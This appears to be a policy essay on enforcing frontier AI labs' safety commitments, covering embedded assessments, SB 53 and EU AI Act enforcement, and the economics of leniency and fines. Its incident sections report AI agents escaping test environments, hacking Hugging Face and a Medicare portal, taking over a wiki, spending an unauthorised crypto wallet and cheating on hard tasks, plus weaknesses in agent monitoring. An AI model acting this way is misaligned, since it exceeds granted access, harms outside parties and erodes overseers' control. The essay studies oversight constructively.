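Researchers have already persuaded lab staff to talk without any power to compel them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers, including current and former employees of frontier labs. The interviewers explained how they would protect participants' anonymity before asking for consent, and the published list identifies people only by descriptions such as "Research Scientist" at a "Frontier AI Company". But they asked mostly about the future of AI research and how to govern it. An employee willing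 to discuss those topics anonymously may still refuse to describe a test that their own team recently skipped.

In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, looked further into companies' internal practices for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring of it. The answers included information the companies had not published. METR also interviewed staff, including an Anthropic employee who described the company's main defence against models that cheat in training. The companies agreed that METR could publish the report without their approval.

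A questionnaire gives a regulator comparable answers from several labs, but company lawyers can review every sentence before the regulator sees it. Interview answers are harder to compare, but also harder for the company to control. The two work well together if the interviewer bases questions on the written answers, for example by asking an engineer to describe the last time staff followed a procedure that the company says it always follows.

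In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One evaluator spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

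The second assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They asked staff how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and then requested a more complete set of records. They still couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

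Both assessments showed that outsiders can learn things inside a lab that they would struggle to learn elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about interviews, because the evaluators relied mainly on testing systems and reading records. They also didn't test how staff behave when an answer could lead to a fine, because Anthropic was taking part in a voluntary pilot and OpenAI had agreed to an investigation of an incident that was already public. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised them ongoing access.

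Charnock and colleagues argue that talking to staff gives evaluators knowledge that formal documents rarely contain, and lets them compare the company's official account with how people experience the work. Evaluators who attend meetings can also see whether managers make decisions the way the written procedure requires. But the paper warns that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Evaluators who can read a lab's internal messages might therefore miss the most useful conversations.

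Staff may come to trust an evaluator they see every day over a long period, but the evaluator may also become friendly with them and soften the findings. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who don't work at the lab review the findings periodically. The paper's main safeguard against misleading answers is to check what staff say against documents and direct tests, since none of these sources is reliable enough alone.

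### A model interview about a late evaluation

Suppose a lab must test a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab released the model on 3 June but dated its evaluation report 12 June. The lab says it finished the tests in May and only the report was late. An inspector chooses an engineer from the list of people who ran the tests and meets him alone.

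The interviewer starts by telling the employee what she can and can't promise. She won't give the lab his name or repeat his words to his managers, but a court could order her agency to disclose her notes, and colleagues might guess that he spoke to her. She can't offer leniency to him or to the lab, because other officials decide on penalties. He doesn't have to answer her questions. If the law protects him from retaliation, she tells him where to complain and by when.

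She then asks him to describe the two weeks before the release in his own words. She does this before mentioning the late report so that her questions don't suggest an answer. The table shows what she asks next and how she can check his replies.

| Question | Record to check |
|---|---|
| Which tests had finished by 3 June, and which hadn't? | Computer logs showing when each test started and ended |
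| Which version of the model did you test? | Version identifiers in the test results and the release file |
| Who decided that the release could go ahead, and what did they know? | Approval forms, messages and meeting notes from that week |
| Has a test ever finished after a release before? | Test and release dates for the lab's earlier models |
| Who else would remember this? | Separate interviews with those people |

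Suppose an employee tells an inspector that most of the pre-release tests ended on 30 May, but that one set hadn't begun by the release because his manager thought it could wait. The inspector then asks the lab for the logs of every pre-release test from the past year, because asking only for that set's results would reveal what he had told her.

If the logs show that all the tests ended in May, he may have misremembered, or another team may have run the last set, so she interviews him again before drawing a conclusion. If they show that the last set started on 5 June, the lab released the model before finishing a required safety test and gave the regulator a false explanation. She would then need to find out whether whoever wrote that explanation knew it was false, and a warning for late paperwork would no longer be enough.

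## How AI labs' breaches have been treated so far

Real breaches by AI labs have been harder to judge than a report that arrives nine days late. The labs wrote many of the rules themselves and often dispute what those rules require. Penalties are also new. California made labs' safety frameworks legally binding in January 2026, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026.

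### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous flaws, reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies complied.

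In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed from outside whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and searched for evidence published by the end of 2024 that each company had met each indicator. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

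A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, and scored an indicator as zero if they found no adequate evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. A company that met 24 of the 30 indicators but published evidence for only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that met 15 and documented them all. The commitment on weights was also a poor fit for some signatories, because they largely don't develop models.

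The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may have kept more of their promises, or they may just publish more. The scores also can't show how having no penalties at all affects compliance, because nobody knows how much of this work the companies would have done without promising to.

### Frameworks that gave way to a release

Safety frameworks are easier to check because they are more specific. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI companies' frameworks with what the companies release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic up to early 2026. The OpenAI case led to an accusation under Californian law. The other three cases vary in how clearly they count as breaches.

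Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update to a model materially increases its performance. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on that model all along.

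If Google finished its tests before the launch and published the results a week late, the breach was minor. If it relied on tests of the previous model, users had a much more capable model for a week before anyone had properly evaluated it. The public facts fit both accounts. An inspector could check the test logs to see which is true, but the Midas Project had only a spokesperson's answers.

xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks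 by itself, as coding models do.

A small breach may have led to a larger one here, since the document was late and a subsequent release seemed to break its main rule. But a company that put little effort into its safety policy would probably have done both anyway. Gallagher reports a figure of 49% for a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, just inside the limit. xAI may have aimed for the threshold, or it may have been improving its models and happened to land there.

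In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Companies are free to rewrite voluntary policies, so a regulator would have had no violation to forgive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

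Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason more relevant to leniency. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Models of enforcement predict this kind of pressure when a test result has drastic consequences. But the consequence Anthropic feared was losing ground to its competitors, which a regulator can't waive as it can a fine.

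### An accusation under California's new law

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about whether they have. In the framework, a company must explain how it will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company largely decides what else to promise, and it can change the framework later.

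The first public accusation came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework, and the first model of any kind to get that rating. The Midas Project said the rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

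OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework requires these safeguards only if a model both poses a high cybersecurity risk and has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones and its experts' judgment. It also accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

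Several outside critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could hardly be sure the new one lacked autonomy. It added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. That criticism seems fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because SB 53 lets a company amend its framework and OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence first.

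OpenAI's position is that it worded a sentence badly but committed no violation. If its critics are right, it omitted a safeguard against a model that deceives its developers, and the lack of known harm wouldn't make that minor. If the state accepted ambiguity as an excuse, labs would have a reason to write vaguely.

The accusation also depended on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a lab that had published less would have been harder to accuse. OpenAI had announced the "high" rating itself, and Gallagher notes that the company acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

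California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, and Nolan reports that the total could reach several million depending on the breach's severity and duration. Gallagher doubts that fines of this size deter anyone, since Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine could still affect labs more than its size alone would, as fines did with American paper mills, if labs took it as a sign that the state would punish the next breach too.

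In February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating. Investigators often have good reasons for secrecy, but until the office announces a decision, other labs can't tell whether it thinks OpenAI complied, has chosen to be lenient, or is preparing a case.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the new framework significantly thinner, and says it defines levels of risk without binding the company to do anything specific about them. On this account, Anthropic was minimising its legal obligations. That is an inference about motive, but any lab has an incentive to do this, because each promise it adds to the binding document is another one the state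 can fine it for breaking.

One argument for some leniency towards small breaches is that companies that write their own rules can respond to penalties by promising less. If California fined a lab for finishing one of its twenty promised tests a day late, the lab could promise fewer tests next year. The argument is weaker where the law sets minimum standards, because the lab can't lower those by rewriting its framework.

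### Europe's year of grace

The European Commission began leniently, promising that for the first year it would treat signatories of the EU's code of practice as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative".

Compliance during that year was uneven. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train their models on. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, by January 2026 open-source providers such as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so some companies complied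 without that threat. The lack of fines may explain why some of the largest apparently didn't comply, but large commercial labs may also have more to lose by naming their sources.

Labs also differed in how much access they gave officials. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model so officials could consider its cybersecurity risks. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model, and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access if needed, which is much what a regulator practising responsive regulation would say.

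Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

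According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also fine a company for refusing to answer its questions or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The office can therefore be lenient about a breach and still penalise a lab for hiding it.

Staffing may limit how far the AI Office uses these powers. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

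Some developers received no request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If so, companies that talked to officials early avoided some formal paperwork. This was a small reward for cooperation, but a risky one if officials learned less from those conversations than they would have from written answers.

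### From a private briefing to a possible investigation

By then the Commission was dealing with more serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials said the companies would send more information and left open whether a formal inquiry would follow.

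In August both companies published longer accounts. OpenAI's appeared alongside reports by two independent firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies admitted the incidents had gone further than they had first said. The companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that had given the models internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the models resorted to cheating.

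Like a skipped test, these mistakes could have looked minor at the time. If an inspector had found a test environment with a misconfigured connection in June, before any model had used it, the fault would have counted as a minor violation. The inspector could have forgiven it and still prevented a hack, but only by confirming the repair.

The Commission has since become more formal. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. It had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

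On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, however, a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

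The AI Act may not cover the incidents because it exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had disputed the Act's reach when the October requests became public. Stanciuc relays the opposing argument, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the hacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the two companies will escape a penalty because of a gap in the law, and other labs could easily mistake that for leniency.

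So far the Commission has moved step by step, as responsive regulation recommends, from private talks to written requests and perhaps to an investigation. But it is responding to attacks on outside organisations, so these steps are weak evidence of how it would treat an incomplete test record.

### Months between an incident and its disclosure

Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this only after a group of researchers documented it. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was similar to others it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters reported that the company had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

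It isn't clear that OpenAI had a duty to report the wiki incident. The EU code it had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but neither category clearly fits, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents. In mid-September, it published six more cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

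By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Most of the 19 happened in May or June.

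The most damaging delay concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. The table compares this breach with two other incidents.

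| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the public did, according to Reuters | By early September, through outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email from OpenAI |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October, on OpenAI's disclosure page |

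OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently didn't know about the breach, which its security team found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, but a promise of leniency could have shortened the second.

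The email went to an address where the public reports security flaws. It offered a briefing and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The government caused some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027.

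OpenAI says it has responded to incidents like these by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its automated grading, and extending its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning and evaluation. If these changes work, they may matter more than any penalty. But this is OpenAI's own account, so a regulator would want an outsider to test the changes.

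### Do these responses punish candour?

There is a good case that labs that report their breaches end up worse off than labs that keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacks before the public knew, and they are the two companies it may now investigate. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, and the prime minister publicly rebuked it. A lab that had found a similar breach and kept quiet might have avoided all of this. Coors had a similar experience when it reported its own emissions to Colorado. Reuters' account of the wiki incident fits this view, since OpenAI had just seen how people reacted to the Hugging Face disclosure.

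Published lists of incidents can penalise openness too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources. Of these, 21 came from safety documents Anthropic published about its own models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by number of incidents would make Anthropic look worst, largely because it reported so many.

On the other view, officials have objected to the delays as well as the breaches, and labs that report breaches sooner will be treated better. Albanese complained that OpenAI had waited, so an email in mid-August would probably have been received better than one in September. Silence about the wiki didn't protect OpenAI either. Outsiders exposed the incident, and the company then had to explain both what its agents had done and why it had hidden it. Within weeks it was disclosing more incidents than before. Criticism for concealment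 may therefore have made OpenAI more open, even if criticism of the original hack had briefly made it less so.

The second view fits the Australian case better. It is too early to say which fits the European case, because that depends on how the Commission treats the two companies' decision to come forward. If it fines them and gives no visible credit for the early briefing, other labs will conclude that the briefing was worthless. If it drops the matter because they cooperated, labs may conclude that briefing the Commission excuses a hack. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the credit should also be smaller if the Commission would soon have found out anyway. It might have, since a hacked company may well notice the breach.

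A reduced fine might not matter much to either lab. Publicity, customers' reactions and the prospect of new laws could all hurt them more, and a regulator controls none of these. A regulator can promise to keep a report confidential, but keeping the Medicare breach from the Australian public would have been hard to justify.

### Why nobody can yet tell what leniency does

The Commission made its good-faith promise to every company that signed the code, so there is no comparable group of signatories that it treated strictly from the start. Companies that refused to sign would make a poor comparison, because their reasons for refusing could also affect how well they comply. There are also few cases to study. California's law has produced one prominent accusation against one company, and the possible European investigations involve two companies.

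The public cases are also a skewed sample. If the AI Office overlooked some late or incomplete documents during its first year, it probably did so privately. Journalists write about the breaches that officials didn't let pass or that were too serious to overlook, so the public cases leave out quiet forgiveness, both where it worked and where it failed.

Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether labs change their habits, and counts of published incidents are as hard to interpret as counts of recorded violations. If OpenAI publishes fewer incidents next year, it may just be finding fewer of those that occur. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own evaluations found that its Astra model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. In several of the published cases, the evidence that a model had doubted whether it had permission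 came from its written reasoning.

The summaries of training data may provide an earlier clue, because anyone can read them and the labs don't have to report on themselves. In January 2026, before labs could be fined, the leading commercial developers' summaries were vague. If the summaries for models released since August are much more detailed, the threat of a fine may be the reason, although the labs will also have had several more months to prepare.

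## How lab commitments could be enforced when breaches are hard to see

A skipped safety test harms nobody at the time and may leave no record, so a regulator could easily miss it. If the regulator rarely finds such breaches, or fines them lightly, a lab risks so little by keeping quiet that even generous leniency may not persuade it to confess.

### Four proposals

Compliance reviews would be the smallest change. Homewood and colleagues propose that a lab voluntarily hire an outside firm to check whether it is following its own safety framework, though not whether the framework is adequate. Many promises in these frameworks are too vague to check, so the lab can first turn each one into specific controls that a reviewer marks as done or not done. For example, a promise to keep a model's risk assessment accurate could become a rule that staff meet to review the assessment after every release.

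The reviewer tests a random selection of controls, which is more likely to catch habitual lapses than a single one. If a lab has 100 controls and skipped one, a reviewer who tests 30 has a 30% chance of finding it. If the lab skipped five, the reviewer has about an 84% chance of finding at least one.

Staff may follow the rules more closely only while they expect a review. Homewood and colleagues point out that timing reviews to coincide with releases could make this useful, because staff would then be most careful when the risk is highest. The main weakness of these reviews is that the lab chooses the reviewer and decides whether a bad result will delay anything. If it won't, the lab has little reason to fix what the reviewer finds.

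*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes deeper audits that cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper calls for the most advanced labs to reach the second soon. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the fourth level, which isn't yet feasible.

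An auditor can check every document a lab hands over and still miss one the lab withheld. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers and accounting for how a lab uses its computing power. This accounting could expose a skipped test, because the computing time needed to run it would be missing from the logs.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a safe harbour for auditors and good-faith researchers, who might otherwise face lawsuits or lose access to a lab's models. They are wary of shielding developers from liability in return for audits, because a broad shield for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators. Neither proposal would reduce the penalty for a lab that confesses to a breach.

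In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that government supervisors oversee labs continuously. By law, a company could train the most powerful models only if it accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. They would then decide how to respond, with options ranging from informal advice to delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. Wills expects labs to be open with supervisors because openness can earn them lighter oversight.

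Supervision therefore offers labs the most direct reward for candour, but the supervisor has to be able to tell whether the candour is genuine. A lab could admit to a few late reports to earn trust, then skip a test once oversight was lighter. Some American workplace inspectors remembered firms that had exploited them in this way. Wills also acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or defer too much to the industry.

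The opposite approach is a fixed schedule of penalties that officials have little power to vary. A law might charge $50,000 for each day an evaluation is late and $20 million for one that the lab never runs. Labs would know the penalties in advance, and lobbying an official for leniency would be pointless. But a schedule would not help find breaches. Lawmakers would also have to set the penalties before anyone knows which breaches will matter, so the fine for skipping a test for biological weapons might be the same as the fine for skipping a test for rude language.

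| Proposal | Chance of finding a breach | Lab's reason to admit one | Cost of hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviews | Higher for repeated lapses, if the lab agrees to a review | Weak, though staff may talk if results stay private | Small unless findings delay a release |
| Audits | Higher, but limited by what the lab can withhold | Weak without a separate discount | Set by the law behind the audit |
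| Supervision | Probably highest, with enough skilled staff | Lighter oversight | Closer scrutiny, a delayed launch or a lost licence |
| Fixed penalties | Unchanged | Only a discount written into the schedule | Known in advance, so the lab can budget for it |

Supervision looks strongest in the table, but it needs the most staff and gives officials the most power. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full paper behind Wills's argument, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and concludes that frontier AI is such a case. The proposals could also be combined, with audits to find breaches, a schedule to set minimum penalties, and supervisors using their discretion above the minimum.

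### What Illinois and Congress would require

Illinois has gone further than other American states on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the Act's other rules on frameworks and reports. The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials and can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version.

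The auditor has to say whether the lab "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, so the auditor might never mention a late report or an incomplete test record. In effect, the Act lets the auditor decide how much deviation to tolerate.

Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The Act has no cure period and no set discount for self-reporting. The attorney general could still be lenient with a lab that reported itself, but the lab couldn't be sure of that in advance.

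Illinois requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois Act defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a lab doesn't have to report a skipped test as an incident. The Act also exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, which should make labs more candid, since publicity may worry them more than the fine.

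Under the Act, a lab that fails to file its annual registration statement can owe $1,000 for each day it is late. This gives a late lab a reason to file quickly, though the $9,000 it could owe after nine days is too little to affect a large company.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that rely on a stronger threat than fines. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version included independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that varied by company size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced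 AI*, 2026). None of the three is law, but the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

If a lab needs approval to sell a model, it has to submit the test result first, so a missing test is obvious. Under a system of fines, the regulator has to discover that a test is missing. A regulator that grants approvals would still have to check whether the lab ran the test properly, and approval before release does little about models that a lab uses only internally.

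### A skipped test worth $5 million

Suppose a lab with annual turnover of $50 billion can gain $5 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing a model slightly sooner, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. If the fine is $1 million, the most California allows for one violation, the expected cost is $100,000. Even if detection were certain, the lab would keep $4 million after paying the fine. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. Its expected cost would be $150 million, thirty times the gain.

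A lab that has skipped the test will confess if the penalty for a reported breach is no higher than the expected cost of staying silent. The table shows the highest penalty at which a lab would confess under each of the two maximum fines, and for a lab that expects to pay only $20 million if caught.

| Fine the lab expects if caught | Highest reported penalty that brings disclosure, 10% detection | Highest reported penalty that brings disclosure, 50% detection |
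|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $20 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| $1.5 billion | $150 million | $750 million |

A regulator could get the lab to report a breach by cutting the $1 million fine to $100,000, but the lab would still be $4.9 million better off for breaking the rule. If audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, the regulator could charge $500,000 for a reported breach, and the lab would still profit from skipping the test. A regulator in this position can use leniency to learn about breaches but can't deter them.

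With the $1.5 billion maximum fine and a 10% chance of detection, the regulator could set the penalty for a self-reported breach anywhere between $5 million and $150 million. A lab that skipped the test and confessed would then lose money overall, but it would expect to lose more by staying silent. A penalty of $50 million, for example, would be 97% below the maximum and still ten times what the lab gained.

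Illinois's higher cap for later violations doesn't help much. A lab that skipped a test might also publish an incomplete report and make a false statement about following its framework. If a court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million. The lab would still profit on average unless the chance of detection exceeded 71%.

### When the lab doesn't expect the maximum

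Regulators rarely impose the largest fine the law allows, and a lab's lawyers will know that. If the chance of detection is 10%, skipping the test saves the lab money on average unless it expects a fine of at least $50 million if caught. That is only a thirtieth of the EU maximum, but a regulator that has never fined an AI lab may struggle to convince labs that it would impose even that much.

Raising the chance of detection to 50% lowers the fine needed for compliance to $10 million. In this example, audits change the lab's choice only if it expects a fine between $10 million and $50 million. The lab would skip the test despite audits if it expected a smaller fine, and would run it without them if it expected a larger one. A lab that expects a $20 million fine would skip the test at 10% detection and run it at 50%.

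Regulators also let many known violations go unfined. American pulp and paper mills received about one fine for every 18 violations in the records Shimshack and Ward studied. If an AI regulator fined labs for only about one in 18 of the skipped tests it found, the expected cost of the full $1.5 billion fine would drop from $150 million to about $8.3 million. If the regulator also settled for half the maximum, the expected cost would drop to about $4.2 million, and the lab would gain by skipping the test.

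The $5 million gain may also be too low. A company with $50 billion in turnover takes in about $137 million a day. It would earn most of that whether or not it launched a new model early, but beating a rival to market could be worth hundreds of millions. With a 10% chance of detection, a gain above $150 million would exceed the expected cost of even the EU's maximum fine.

### Rules for forgiving a breach

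A regulator could limit forgiveness to breaches that the lab reports before anyone else does and then corrects. Requiring correction matters because it can take away what the lab gained from the breach. Suppose a lab that skipped a test has to withdraw its model until it has run the test, and so loses the $5 million. The lab then gains nothing by skipping the test and confessing, even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

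But correction also makes confession more expensive, because the lab must give up what it gained from the breach. Suppose the gain is $5 million and the lab expects a $20 million fine if it is caught. With a 10% chance of detection, silence costs it $2.5 million on average, counting both the fine and the lost gain. Confessing costs $5 million even with full forgiveness, so the lab will stay silent. With a 50% chance of detection, silence costs $12.5 million on average, and the lab will confess as long as the penalty for a reported breach is no more than $7.5 million.

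Requiring the lab to report first can also discourage disclosure. An engineer might tell the regulator while managers are still working out what happened, and the lab would lose its discount because it took the time to investigate carefully. If a lab suspected that someone had already reported it, it would have little reason to come forward. The regulator could reduce this problem by accepting a short early notice that the lab completes later, as Illinois does with incident reports. It could also let labs report anything they find while preparing for an audit, up to the day the auditor asks for the relevant records.

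A separate penalty for concealment would make silence more expensive without raising the penalty for the breach. If the lab in the last example faced another $40 million for hiding the skipped test, silence would cost it $6.5 million on average at a 10% chance of detection. It would then confess if the penalty for a reported breach were $1.5 million or less. Illinois bans materially false statements about following a framework, but the penalty cap is the same as for other violations, so the attorney general can't penalize the lie much more heavily than the breach.

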